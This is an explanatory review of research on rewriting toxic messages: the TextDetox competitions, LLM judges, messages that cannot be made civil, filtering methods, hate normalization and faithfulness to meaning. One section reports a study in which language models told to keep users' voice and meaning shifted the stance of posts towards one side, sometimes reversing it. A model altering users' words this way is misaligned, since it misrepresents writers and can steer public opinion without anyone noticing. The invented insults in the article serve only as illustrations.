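The automatic score and the judge's score differed widely for o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025. The organisers gave it only a short instruction. Its automatic score in English was 0.688, well below the 0.822 for human rewrites, but its score from the judge was 0.893, level with the best entry in the competition and above the 0.846 for human rewrites. It was the newest OpenAI model in the comparison. Much more capable models have appeared since, so the 2025 results probably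 understate what a current model can do, especially in languages where the older ones did badly.

### Do the scores agree with human ratings?

Researchers usually answer this with a rank correlation, which measures how similarly a program and a group of people order the same rewrites. If there are no ties, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of rewrite $i$. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders give about 0. Suppose people rank four rewrites A, B, C, D, from best to worst, and a program ranks them B, C, A, D. The differences are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so $\rho = 1 - 36/60 = 0.4$.

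Dementieva and colleagues tried several general-purpose language models as judges, including GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3. On fluency, every model's correlation with human ratings was below 0.35, which is worse than the program in the example that ranked the best rewrite third. The models did better on the other measures, reaching roughly 0.6 for content and 0.7 for toxicity in their strongest languages. The organisers chose the specially trained Llama 3.1 8B because it did best in most languages.

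The low figures for fluency are partly due to the ratings. About 92% of the rated pairs in the training data had full marks for fluency, so there was little variation for a judge to predict. When the organisers trained their own judge on these ratings, it learned to rate everything as fluent.

A benchmark from July 2025 tested the automatic measures and LLM judges more systematically in the nine languages of the 2024 competition. The organisers' project page, TextDetox's *Multilingual Text Detoxification*, lists it as a paper for the 2026 conference LREC. No scoring method was best everywhere:

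| Measure | Where an automatic measure agreed best with people | Where a language model agreed best with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Amharic, Chinese, English | Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Ukrainian |
| Content | Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German, Hindi | English, Russian, Spanish |
| Toxicity | Chinese | The other eight |

This comparison measured fluency automatically with XCOMET-lite. Dang and D'Elia write that XCOMET agrees almost perfectly with human ratings of fluency, and they attribute this finding to the competition's organisers. The benchmark makes that hard to believe, because XCOMET-lite did worse than language models in four languages, and the organisers had found correlations below 0.35 for similar ones. Unless the two tests differ greatly, XCOMET-lite's agreement with human ratings in those languages must also be low.

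For the joint score, a combination of automatic measures matched human judgments better than any single language model, except in Russian and Spanish, where GPT-4.1 mini did better. Using XCOMET-lite for fluency and content and GPT-4.1 mini for toxicity improved the match further in five languages. This seems a sensible way to score rewrites, but it may not work equally well on other data. On a separate set of Russian sentences, the classifier matched human judgments of toxicity better than the language models did, the opposite of the Russian result in the main test.

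These correlations also suggest that readers probably wouldn't notice a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 in $J$.

### Differences between languages

The 2025 results vary widely between languages. Raw scores are a poor basis for comparing languages because the scores for copying and human rewriting also differ between them. The last column below shows how much of the gap between those two scores the best system closed, using the automatic scores. In English, for example, it closed $(0.742 - 0.353)/(0.822 - 0.353) = 83\%$ of the gap.

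| Language | Copying | Deleting | Best system | Human rewrites | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.353 | 0.473 | 0.742 | 0.822 | 83% |
| French | 0.447 | 0.518 | 0.802 | 0.905 | 78% |
| German | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.798 | 0.936 | 62% |
| Chinese | 0.477 | 0.516 | 0.618 | 0.850 | 38% |
| Tatar | 0.510 | 0.573 | 0.617 | 0.825 | 34% |
| Hebrew | 0.425 | 0.436 | 0.531 | 0.772 | 31% |
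| Hinglish | 0.419 | 0.425 | 0.511 | 0.781 | 25% |
| Amharic | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.491 | 0.742 | 11% |

Systems did well in French even though the teams had no French training pairs, presumably because the models had already seen a great deal of French. They did worst in Amharic, which had 400 pairs. GemDetox scored 0.446 in Amharic, lower than copying the input unchanged. Dang and D'Elia read 150 of its outputs in each language and found that roughly 30% of the Amharic ones were ungrammatical or meaningless. Their training raised the score from 0.43 to 0.56 in Tatar and from 0.40 to 0.51 in Hinglish, but in Amharic the score fell from 0.47 to 0.45.

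They also tested which features of a language best predict GemDetox's score. Grouping the 15 languages by how much text and software exist for them accounted for about 67% of the variation between languages, and grouping them by language family accounted for 59%. Languages with a lot of text and software often belong to the same families, so the two groupings overlap, and 15 languages are too few to separate their effects. The measures may also be less accurate in some languages, as they were in Chinese and Hindi in 2024.

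The test data can add to the problem, as it does in Hebrew. Dang and D'Elia found that the Hebrew toxic sentences mix insults, partisan hatred and ordinary political disapproval. GemDetox sometimes removed legitimate criticism and sometimes left the hostility in place. The LLM judge gave the human rewrites in Hebrew 0.528 and GemDetox's 0.681. GemDetox may have written better Hebrew rewrites than people did, but I suspect the judge's scores are unreliable, because its training ratings included no Hebrew.

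Variation within a language causes mistakes too. GemDetox repeatedly missed "vale pico", a vulgar South American expression for "worthless". One message containing it was about a dog that had taken its soft toy. The Spanish word for a female dog, "perra", is also an insult for a woman, and GemDetox changed it to "novia", or girlfriend, and left "vale pico" in. Even in French, where GemDetox had its best score, it replaced a sexist insult with "idiots" and left the sentence abusive.

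Word lists still helped in Tatar, where the best entry combined mT0 with vocabulary replacement. Deleting words found on a list of about 15,600 also beat both GemDetox and GPT-4. The organisers had added translated Russian words to that list, and many Tatar obscenities come from Russian.

The quality of toxic-word lists varies by language. Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, count 140,517 entries for Russian and 133 for Hindi. They used the lists to mark toxic words for an mT0 model they had trained further, and ran a message through the model again if a classifier still considered it toxic. Their system averaged 0.612 on the nine languages, while the mT0 model they had started from scored 0.675. They report strong detoxification but some loss of similarity to the original messages, so the extra pass may have removed too much.

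### The closure of Perspective

Many researchers have relied on Google's Perspective API to decide what counts as toxic, but the service closes on December 31, 2026. The CLEF competitions depend on it less than most projects do because their organisers trained and published their own classifiers, which anyone can download to repeat the scoring.

Perspective still influenced which sentences the systems had to rewrite. For the French test, the organisers began with 50,000 sentences from Reddit and kept the 12,601 that Perspective had scored at 50 or more out of 100. For Italian, they used its scores to exclude tweets that were not toxic enough or too severe. Using the scores to judge severity is doubtful because, as Hartmann and colleagues explain, they express confidence, not severity. The organisers may have removed the most obviously toxic tweets and kept some vicious ones that Perspective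 was less certain about.

After the closure, researchers won't be able to add new French or Italian sentences by the same procedure, check Perspective scores in older papers, or score a new system in the same way as an old one. They can use another classifier, but the results won't be comparable. The competitions give an idea of how much scores can change. Between 2024 and 2025, the organisers replaced the classifier and changed the other measures but kept the same 600 test sentences in each of the nine original languages. The average score for copying those sentences unchanged rose from 0.126 to 0.475.

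## Which abusive messages cannot be made harmless by rewording?

The organisers of the 2025 competition chose test sentences that people could rewrite, but many abusive messages can't be rewritten because they contain nothing except an insult. "You are an idiot, Sam" is one example, whereas "This is a stupid plan and you are an idiot for backing it" also contains an objection to the plan that the writer could state politely.

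A message can be detoxified if it has a point that can be stated without abuse. Some messages, like the one to Sam, have no point apart from the abuse. Others have a point that is itself harmful. "Northlanders tend to have poor characters" is politer than "Northlanders are scum" but makes much the same claim about a whole nationality.

People can disagree about which messages can be made harmless by rewording. Logacheva and colleagues consider a description of Wikipedia as "nothing but a bunch of American racists" offensive in content as well as form, and prefer to leave such cases out of their corpus. But an accusation of racism can be true, and another researcher might well accept "I think many of Wikipedia's American editors are racist" as a rewrite because it makes the accusation without name-calling.

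### How many messages are beyond rewriting?

About 40% of the toxic sentences in the ParaDetox project ended up without an acceptable rewrite. The share was 29% for sentences from Reddit, 34% for those from Twitter and 56% for those from Jigsaw's comment collections.

The 40% figure probably overstates how many of the sentences were impossible to rewrite. A worker who gave up on a sentence could say that it was meaningless, that it wasn't offensive in the first place, or that removing the offence would change its meaning. Only the last reason concerns whether an offensive sentence can be made civil. The 40% also includes sentences whose rewrites failed later checks, perhaps because the worker did a poor job.

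Some of the decisions also look inconsistent. One sentence said that only "a complete idiot" would support the Republican ticket. Workers rejected it as unclear, although "It would be a mistake to support the Republicans" seems a fair rewrite. Yet they rewrote "some idiots no longer believe in national sovereignty" by changing "idiots" to "people".

Figures for other languages vary even more. The Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Amharic and German figures below come from the study of nine languages by Dementieva and colleagues, and the Japanese figure comes from the overview of the 2025 competition.

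| Language | Sentences considered | Sentences rewritten | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1,380 | 1,000 | 72% |
| English (ParaDetox) | 21,000 | 12,610 | 60% |
| Arabic | 2,100 | 1,181 | 56% |
| Hindi | 2,328 | 1,007 | 43% |
| Amharic | 2,995 | 1,000 | 33% |
| German | 3,521 | 1,103 | 31% |
| Japanese | 3,488 | 600 | 17% |

These differences reflect where the sentences came from more than the languages themselves. The Chinese team had already removed comments in which half or more of the words were toxic. The Japanese sentences came from an anonymous forum, and most of those the annotator rejected were entirely toxic. Much of the German material came from collections of offensive and hateful comments about politics. A platform would have to measure for itself how much of the abuse posted there it could rewrite.

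The French data for the 2025 competition suggest that the worst messages are the hardest to rewrite. Before the manual work, the organisers used a large language model to identify which sentences a person could detoxify. It rejected about half of the Reddit sentences that Perspective had scored at 75 or more out of 100, but only 22% of those between 50 and 75. These scores measure confidence that a sentence is toxic rather than how severe it is, so the sentences rejected more often were the most clearly toxic ones, which may not be the worst.

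### What a rewrite could keep, form by form

An insult within an argument is the easiest kind of abuse to rewrite, because the argument can stand without it. But some contempt can remain even after the insult is removed. Logacheva and colleagues consider "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" another sentence that is impossible to detoxify. Rewriting it as "Can't you figure it out?" removes the word "dumb" but still implies it.

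Threats often come with a demand, which a rewrite could keep. For example, "Shut up, you lazy Northlander, or I'll break your arm" could become "Please stop talking." But this would hide the threat of violence from the reader, who may urgently need to know about it. "If you keep talking, I will have to hurt you" keeps the warning, but it is still a threat, and arguably a more frightening one.

A hateful generalisation sometimes comes from a real grievance. If someone writes "Two Northlanders cheated me, they're all scum", a rewrite could keep the first half but would have to drop the second, which may be the part the writer cared about most. If the message contains only the generalisation, politer wording doesn't make it harmless. ParaDetox workers gave up on rewriting "obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives", which has no rude word to replace.

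Implicit slurs present a similar problem, because the reader has to infer the abuse. "Count the spoons after a Northlander visits" implies that Northlanders steal. A rewrite that said so openly would be more offensive than the original, and one that left the accusation out would lose the message's meaning. Coded slurs are slightly easier, because a program that recognised the code could replace it with the group's ordinary name, but that would help only if the rest of the message were harmless.

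Bullying can consist of repeated messages like "Nice haircut", which contain no abusive wording to remove. Even when the messages are insults, a system that rewrites them doesn't stop ten classmates from messaging the same child every morning.

Trolling may not need rude words either, as with "Aren't dogs just better?" on the forum for cat owners. If a troll asked this more crudely, a rewrite could remove the crude language and keep the question. That would help readers understand a sincere writer, but it would leave a troll with a provocation that moderators find harder to justify deleting.

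The competitions mostly avoided these difficulties. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024), the organisers' description of the earlier competition, excludes sarcasm, passive aggression and direct hatred of a group where "no neutral content can be found", on the grounds that their intent would be hard to make non-toxic by rewriting. As Dang and D'Elia note, the 2025 competition had the same restriction, although the Hinglish team drew partly on posts labelled "covertly aggressive". A high score in either competition is therefore very weak evidence that a system can handle threats, stereotypes or campaigns of harassment.

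### Flagging the messages that can't be rewritten

A system for real platforms would receive all of these messages, so it would need to recognise the ones it shouldn't rewrite. The first attempt was DetoxLLM, described in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations* (Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024). DetoxLLM explains why a message is toxic and then rewrites it, even if a faithful rewrite is impossible. A separate program compares the rewrite with the original. If their meanings differ, DetoxLLM shows the rewrite with a warning that the meaning may have changed.

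Khondaker and colleagues tested the comparison program on two kinds of pairs. The detoxifiable pairs were ParaDetox sentences with their human rewrites. The non-detoxifiable pairs each matched a sentence that ParaDetox workers had failed to rewrite with DetoxLLM's rewrite of it. The program classified 82.7% of the pairs correctly, compared with 79.3% for the best general-purpose paraphrase detector.

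That result may overstate the program's ability. People wrote all the rewrites of one kind and a language model wrote all those of the other, and ParaDetox workers usually changed only a word or two. A program could therefore do quite well just by detecting how much of the sentence had changed.

A change of meaning is also an unreliable sign that a message can't be detoxified. If DetoxLLM turned the sentence about the plan into "This is a great plan", a warning that the meaning had changed would be correct, but the fault would lie with the rewrite, because the message has an easy civil version. If it turned "Northlanders are scum" into "Northlanders tend to have poor characters", the meaning would hardly change, so the check would give no reason for a warning. The check is useful for catching distortion, but it doesn't detect a harmful point that the rewrite preserves.

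### Choosing between rewriting and filtering

Ke, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *To Paraphrase or Not*, make the decision before rewriting. Their method, Detoxifiability-Aware Detoxification (DID), asks a large language model to judge each toxic comment by three criteria:

- Malicious intent: the comment is so hostile that no version could keep its meaning and be harmless. The threat to break someone's arm would probably count.
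- Value depletion: removing the abuse would also remove the core of what the comment says, as with "You are an idiot, Sam."
- Semantic vacuity: the comment has no real meaning to preserve, as with spam or gibberish.

The model also receives a label for the type of abuse, such as harassment, which Ke and colleagues regard as usually impossible to rewrite. DID filters out comments that the model judges impossible to detoxify. For the others, the model first describes what the writer means, including any hidden hostility, and then writes a new version. A toxicity classifier checks the result. If the new version is still toxic, the model uses its earlier reasoning and the failed attempt to reassess whether the comment can be detoxified. It then either tries another rewrite or filters out the comment.

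One example is a comment that girls are obsessed with Ivy League degrees and that marriage doesn't require a Harvard diploma. The first rewrite said that women tend to overvalue such credentials, and the classifier rejected it. The second said that "some individuals" value them highly but that academic prestige isn't necessary for a successful marriage. This version is harmless and keeps the opinion about marriage, but it drops the claim about women, which was half of the original comment. DID treats the comment as detoxifiable, but a stricter judge might say that only the opinion about marriage could be detoxified.

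Ke and colleagues tested DID on 1,000 toxic comments from Xiaohongshu, a large Chinese social platform whose owner employs some of the researchers. They report two success rates:

$$\text{PSR} = \frac{R}{D}, \qquad \text{DSR} = \frac{R + F}{N}.$$

The paraphrase success rate (PSR) is the number of successful rewrites, $R$, divided by the number of detoxifiable comments, $D$. The detoxification success rate (DSR) adds the number of comments that the system correctly filters out, $F$, to $R$ and divides the sum by the number of all comments, $N$. With the language model DeepSeek-R1, DID had a PSR of 73.0% and a DSR of 92.3%. When the researchers prompted the same model to go through similar steps in one pass, the rates were 54.3% and 63.6%.

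In these numbers, a rewrite counts as successful if a toxicity classifier rates it non-toxic, whether or not it keeps the writer's meaning. Ke and colleagues measure preservation of meaning separately. The classifier agreed with the labels on 91% of Xiaohongshu comments.

For filtered comments, the judge appears to be the system itself. The evidence is in the results for systems that rewrite everything. Their PSR and DSR are identical, so all 1,000 comments must have counted as detoxifiable for them, although Ke and colleagues say that some comments are not. If the system's own verdict does settle the matter, the two rates are enough to work out what happened to the comments:

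| Method, with DeepSeek-R1 | Rewritten successfully | Still toxic after rewriting | Filtered out | DSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction to rewrite | 459 | 541 | 0 | 45.9% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 432 | 364 | 204 | 63.6% |
| DID | 208 | 77 | 715 | 92.3% |

DID produced fewer than half as many successful rewrites as the step-by-step prompt, but its DSR was higher because it filtered out far more comments. DSR counts each filtered comment as a success, so a program that deleted every comment would score 100%.

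Some of the filtering must have been wrong. Ke and colleagues also ran DID on ParaDetox, where people have already written an acceptable rewrite of every sentence. The same calculation implies that DID filtered out about 44% of these sentences, yet its DSR there was 96.8%. The amount filtered also depends heavily on the language model. On the Xiaohongshu comments, DID filtered out about 715 with DeepSeek-R1 but only about 406 with Llama 3.3 70B. On English comments from Jigsaw, it filtered out more with Llama than with DeepSeek. If detoxifiability were a clear property of a message, the two models' results should have been closer.

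Ke and colleagues compared DID's decisions with human judgements on a random sample of Xiaohongshu comments. They don't give the sample size, but the kappa was 0.80, which is good agreement for a question of this kind. So DID's decisions on Chinese comments may be mostly sensible. If so, the result is discouraging for rewriting, because about seven in ten toxic comments on the platform are better deleted.

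Filtering some comments is still better than rewriting all of them. The plain instruction, which didn't allow filtering, left 541 comments toxic, and a system that must rewrite every threat will eventually produce a polite threat. But the 92.3% does not measure how often DID made the right choice. To measure that, people would have to label the comments in advance, without seeing the system's answers.

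### Hate in polite words

Rewriting a hateful message in civil language can remove the wording that filters and moderators rely on to recognize it, without changing its hateful meaning. Readers also rely on that wording, and may dismiss "Northlanders are scum" as a rant but take a calm claim that Northlanders have bad character as a considered opinion.

A rewrite can't be harmless if it preserves a hateful meaning. Khondaker and colleagues tested DetoxLLM on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written sentences that express hatred of groups without openly abusive words. Two toxicity classifiers rated most of the rewrites non-toxic, and an automatic measure rated these as close to the originals in meaning. Khondaker and colleagues count this as a strength, but either the rewrites changed the meaning in ways the similarity measure missed, or some of them were still hateful and the classifiers missed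 that.

It is harder to establish whether polite hate persuades more people. Dang and D'Elia cite research on how euphemisms can bring dehumanising ideas into everyday speech and gradually make hatred seem normal. This makes the worry reasonable, but the research doesn't compare abusive messages with their civil rewrites. None of the rewriting studies above tested this either, though the test would be simple. Researchers could show one group the original message and another the rewrite, then ask both what they think of the people it describes.

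### Aiming for less hate instead of none

In *Proactively Reducing the Hate Intensity of Online Posts via Hate Speech Normalization*, Masud, Bedi and colleagues (2022) accept that a rewritten post may still be hateful. They use "normalization" to mean making a post less intense while keeping its meaning. They argue that asking people to give up hateful language all at once may backfire, and that banned users often move to platforms with looser rules. A milder version could be a first step and would give a platform time to see whether the person's behaviour improves.

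The NACL system first estimates how hateful a post is on a scale from 1 to 10. If the estimate is above 5, the system finds the most hateful phrases and rewrites only those. During training, it received a reward when the estimate for the new version fell to 5 or below and a penalty when it didn't.

In one training pair, for example, the original post says that an immigrant "should be hung or shot" and has an intensity of 8. The milder version says that the immigrant "should be punished" and has an intensity of 4. Removing the call for a killing matters, but the post still calls for someone to be punished and gives no reason except that the person is an immigrant.

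Twenty people rated the intensity of NACL's versions at 4.08 on average. The original posts averaged 7.7, but that figure came from existing scores, which the researchers showed the raters for reference. The raters also gave NACL's versions 4.16 out of 5 for keeping the intended meaning and 4.38 for fluency. On posts from three other sources, the intensity was lower still, between 3.2 and 3.3, but the score for meaning fell to 1.92 on Reddit, 2.6 on Facebook and 2.71 on Gab, a platform known for its loose moderation. NACL therefore probably does make posts less intense to readers, but outside its original data it often seems to do so by losing what the post said.

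A rewrite that turned open hatred into a sly stereotype would count as a great improvement on the intensity scale, because under the labelling instructions, calls for violence score 8 to 10 while implicit hate and dark humour score 1 to 3. NACL also wasn't designed to handle such stereotypes. Masud and colleagues left 1,396 of the 4,423 hateful posts they collected without a milder version because the hate was implicit or the intensity already low.

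Masud and colleagues also argue that milder posts would spread less. They trained a program on Reddit data to predict a post's comment count from features of its text, such as vocabulary and readability. The program predicted fewer comments for the milder versions, and the difference was statistically significant. Nobody posted both versions to test the prediction. Even if it is right, a milder post might receive fewer comments because fewer people bother to object to it.

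Three hate speech detectors also scored the posts before and after rewriting. Among posts that a detector classified as hateful both times, average confidence fell by 0.03 for two detectors and by 0.26 for the third, on a scale from 0 to 1. These drops could mean that the posts became less hateful or that the same hatred became harder to detect. The comparison excludes posts that a detector no longer classified as hateful after rewriting, so it can't show how many rewritten posts would get past a filter.

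Masud and colleagues did not publish their pairs of original and milder messages, because people could use the milder versions to spread hate without a platform noticing. Researchers can request access.

I think making a message less intense is a defensible goal in principle for some messages. A target would rather read "should be punished" than "should be shot", and a writer may accept a small change more readily than a large one. But lower intensity is a poor reason for a platform to publish a post it would otherwise have removed.

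### Running the pairs in reverse

Someone could also swap the two halves of each pair in a parallel corpus and train a model to make civil sentences abusive. Khondaker and colleagues warn that people could misuse their data and models to generate toxic text.

Logacheva and colleagues, who published the ParaDetox corpus openly, expect that a model trained on it to make civil text abusive would work badly. The civil sentences in the corpus are edited versions of abusive ones, and the researchers think these differ in vocabulary and grammar from sentences that were civil to begin with. A model trained on them might therefore do poorly on ordinary text. The researchers call this a hypothesis and didn't test it thoroughly. They also argue, more convincingly, that the corpus adds little to what a malicious person can do, because cruder ways of making text abusive already exist.

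## Does a rewrite keep the writer's meaning, and whose speech is misjudged?

A rewriting system may change a message's point, even when the writer could have stated that point civilly. Suppose a resident writes to the local council: "Someone will die at this bloody crossing, so fix it now, you useless idiots!" A good rewrite might be "Someone will die at this crossing. You have neglected it, so fix it now!" The invented rewrites below are all civil and fluent, but each gets something wrong.

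| Error | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| Invented content | "Someone died at this crossing last year, so fix it now!" |
| Reversed position | "This crossing is safe, and you have looked after it well." |
| Lost anger or urgency | "This crossing could be safer." |
| Excess politeness | "Thank you for all your hard work! Could you please look at the crossing when you have a moment?" |

The resident would probably reject the first two at once. "This crossing could be safer" is harder to object to, because it is true and the resident agrees with it.

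### Invented content and reversed opinions

Early systems often got the facts wrong. The 2021 system of Laugier and colleagues turned a crude complaint that half of all teachers don't care into a claim that half of them have no PhD. It invented more in longer comments. Human raters scored 100 of its rewrites, and only 13% got at least 4 out of 5 on each of civility, fluency and content preservation. For the best older system, the figure was 6%.

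Laugier and colleagues described rewrites that reverse the writer's position as a separate kind of failure but did not count them. *Exploiting Social Media Content for Self-Supervised Style Transfer* (2022) gives a count for a later system trained on the same collection of news comments. That system reversed the writer's opinion in 14% of the sentences, left toxic content in another 14% and made errors of fluency or structure in 11%.

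People can lose a comment's meaning too. A crowd worker hired by Laugier and colleagues rewrote a comment calling a politician the "most incompetent buffoon ever elected" as "you could find out more about it."

### Does the anger survive?

Newer models make fewer errors of this kind, but a rewrite can keep every fact and still misrepresent how the writer feels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites*, give the example of a customer who complains about a slow delivery with words like "trash" and "idiot". A word filter blocks the complaint. A very polite rewrite gets through, but the customer service agent can't tell from it how dissatisfied the customer is. The researchers wanted a rewrite that removes the insults but still sounds dissatisfied.

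ToxiRewriteCN, a dataset built to test for this, contains 1,556 toxic Chinese sentences and dialogues, each with a rewrite that removes the abuse and keeps the emotion. The language model Qwen-Max wrote the first drafts and three native speakers corrected them. The annotators discarded 2,856 of the 5,132 drafts because the originals were too toxic, and another 709 because the originals weren't toxic at all. They accepted only 482 of the remaining 1,567 drafts (31%) without changes.

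Wang and colleagues then had 17 language models rewrite the messages. A classifier sorted the results into toxic, polite and "neutral", which here means that a rewrite keeps the original emotion without the abuse. These are the results for six of the models, with similarity to the original on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Still toxic | Tone kept | Too polite | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
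| GPT-4o | 18.3% | 67.2% | 14.6% | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.2% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 94.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.6% | 62.0% | 7.5% | 94.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9% | 57.8% | 21.3% | 92.5 |
| o1 | 38.5% | 56.8% | 4.8% | 95.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0% | 43.4% | 21.5% | 92.6 |

GPT-4o kept the tone most often of the 17 models, but it still failed on a third of the messages. The similarity scores barely reflect these differences between models. They range only from 92.5 to 95.6, so a researcher who relied on them alone would have missed that some rewrites lost the writer's anger.

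Some of the rewrites that classifiers flag as toxic may only be angry. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed 98.3% of the words that annotators had marked as toxic, yet a separate toxicity classifier passed only 80.9% of its rewrites. Wang and colleagues think such models keep more of the original emotion, which the classifiers misread as toxicity. The rewrites may also be rude in ways the original messages were not. If the classifiers do misread emotion as toxicity, that is another reason not to simply choose the rewrite with the lowest toxicity score.

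GPT-4o's rewrites passed the toxicity classifier 96.6% of the time for single sentences but less than 56% of the time for dialogues with several turns. The second figure is rough because only about 34 of the messages were such dialogues.

In a small preference test, annotators compared an emotional and a polite rewrite of each of 100 messages and picked the one that better preserved the user's intent. They chose the emotional one 79 times, but this criterion favours it almost by definition. The test didn't measure which version the recipient of a complaint would rather read. The dataset leaves out hate speech and personal attacks. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

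### Do language models push opinions in one direction?

If a system reversed opinions at random, its errors might roughly cancel out across many users, but not if it favoured one side. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models for this kind of bias: Gemma 3 (12B and 27B), Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen3 (8B and 32B), Ministral 3 8B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5.6 Luna.

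The models rewrote human-written posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. They also turned single-sentence arguments into posts on abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana legalisation, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms. The instructions were to keep the user's "voice and meaning". For existing posts, the request was to improve the post, make it more engaging or write a more polished version.

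A group of five classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers measured bias as the new text's score minus the original's. In the main analysis, they left out new texts that had switched sides, since few users would publish those. Gemma 3 12B still moved the remaining posts significantly on every topic, towards "in favour" on all except atheism. Most other models followed a similar pattern. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), the July announcement of the results, reports that the models favoured positions including gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and pushed against others including atheism and the death penalty.

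For example, a user wrote under the hashtag #feminist that wanting a better world for everyone apparently "makes me ugly". Llama 3.1 8B's rewrite removed the bitterness and described the writer as "proud to stand up" for such a world and "unapologetically beautiful". The score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

The texts that switched sides show the size of the problem more clearly. In each pair of figures below, the first is the share of opposing texts that were in favour after rewriting, and the second is the share of supporting texts that were against. "In favour" of climate change means acknowledging that it is happening.

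| Topic | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% / 0.4% | 41.7% / 1.2% | 18.8% / 0.9% |
| Climate change | 56.7% / 6.4% | 36.7% / 4.1% | 14.9% / 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% / 0.2% | 22.5% / 1.7% | 20.8% / 0.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% / 7.9% | 8.5% / 4.0% | 3.6% / 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% / 19.3% | 2.1% / 10.6% | 3.6% / 1.5% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% / 21.8% | 2.1% / 13.8% | 1.6% / 11.2% |

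Some models missed sarcasm. One user pretended to be alarmed about ice cracking in summer and added #climatechangehoax. Ministral 3 8B turned this into a sincere warning with #ClimateAction. Other changes are harder to explain as misreadings. For example, Llama 3.1 8B turned a post containing #AbortionIsMurder into one containing #ProChoice.

The classifiers also make mistakes. They judged about 82% of the human-written posts on feminism correctly, so some of the apparent switches, including Luna's 18.8%, may be measurement errors. But random mistakes wouldn't go so heavily in one direction. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added conservative viewpoints to the instructions, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed, which also suggests the scores reflect something real.

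A model's stated opinions only partly predict its edits. The correlation between the two was 0.41, and on atheism the models expressed favourable opinions but tended to shift posts against it. Asking a model for its opinions is therefore not a good way to check whether it will edit fairly.

### From edited posts to public opinion

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled how such edits might affect a whole network. Each simulated user $i$ has an opinion $x_i$ between 0 and 1 and updates it step by step:

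$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i x_i(0) + (1 - \lambda_i) \sum_j W_{ij} f(x_j(t)).$$

Here $x_i(0)$ is user $i$'s original opinion, and $\lambda_i$ is the user's stubbornness, meaning the weight they give to that opinion. The remaining weight goes to other people's posts, and $W_{ij}$ is how strongly user $j$ influences user $i$. The function $f$ converts a person's actual opinion into the one expressed in the edited post.

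In the simplest version, editing pulls each opinion towards a fixed point $\nu$, so that $f(x) = mx + (1-m)\nu$. If everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence, the average opinion eventually shifts by

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

times the average effect of editing everyone's original opinion once. Suppose that the average opinion is 0.50, $\nu$ is 0.75 and $m$ is 0.8. Editing everyone once moves the average by $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$. With $\lambda = 0.3$ the multiplier is $0.7/0.44 \approx 1.6$, so the average ends up at about 0.58 instead of 0.55. The extra shift occurs because people move towards the edited posts they read, then write posts that the model edits again.

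The researchers ran a more realistic version on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users, using Gemma 3 12B's actual edits instead of the simple formula. They assumed 60% of users let the model edit all their posts. On abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off effect. It was strongest when users weren't stubborn, opinion was almost evenly divided, and the model's edits favoured the slightly smaller side.

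The 8.9 figure is the highest result from the settings tested, not a forecast. The formula assumes that people keep adjusting their opinions to what they read, and the simulation leaves out news events and people who stop using the tool. It shows that small biases could add up, but only an experiment with real users could measure how much they do.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also found that a platform's instructions can create a bias. X's "Explain this post" feature uses the language model Grok to add context to a post. On 78 posts about abortion, Grok's statements supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 38). The researchers removed X's guidelines one at a time and traced most of the gap to a guideline about "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Without it, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

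### What carries over to detoxification?

The study tested general improvements to posts, not the removal of abuse. Asking for a "more engaging" post encourages a model to add enthusiasm. A detoxification prompt that allows changes only to abusive words might shift the opinions in posts much less. But hostile words often express the writer's opinion, so removing them could do more damage to posts against something than to posts in favour of it. Researchers could test this by giving a detoxifier equally abusive posts from both sides of each topic and scoring the results in the same way.

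Until then, the sizes of the shifts shouldn't be applied to detoxification. The more general finding is that a model told to preserve the meaning may still change it, and that its errors may favour one side. This probably applies to detoxification too, because developers use the same kinds of model for both tasks.

### How a rewriter inherits a classifier's mistakes

A rewriting system can also change messages that need no change. Most systems rely on a toxicity classifier, and if the classifier wrongly treats a way of speaking as toxic, the system will tend to remove that way of speaking.

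"I ain't doing no dishes" is an ordinary sentence in African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. Suppose a classifier gives it a non-toxicity score of only 0.50 and gives "I'm not doing any dishes" 0.95, and the two sentences have a similarity of 0.85. The reward formula in *Text Detoxification* adds non-toxicity to similarity. With equal weights, the unchanged sentence scores $0.50 + 1 = 1.50$ and the standard English version scores $0.95 + 0.85 = 1.80$. Training on these invented scores would teach the system to remove the dialect, although the original sentence contains no abuse.

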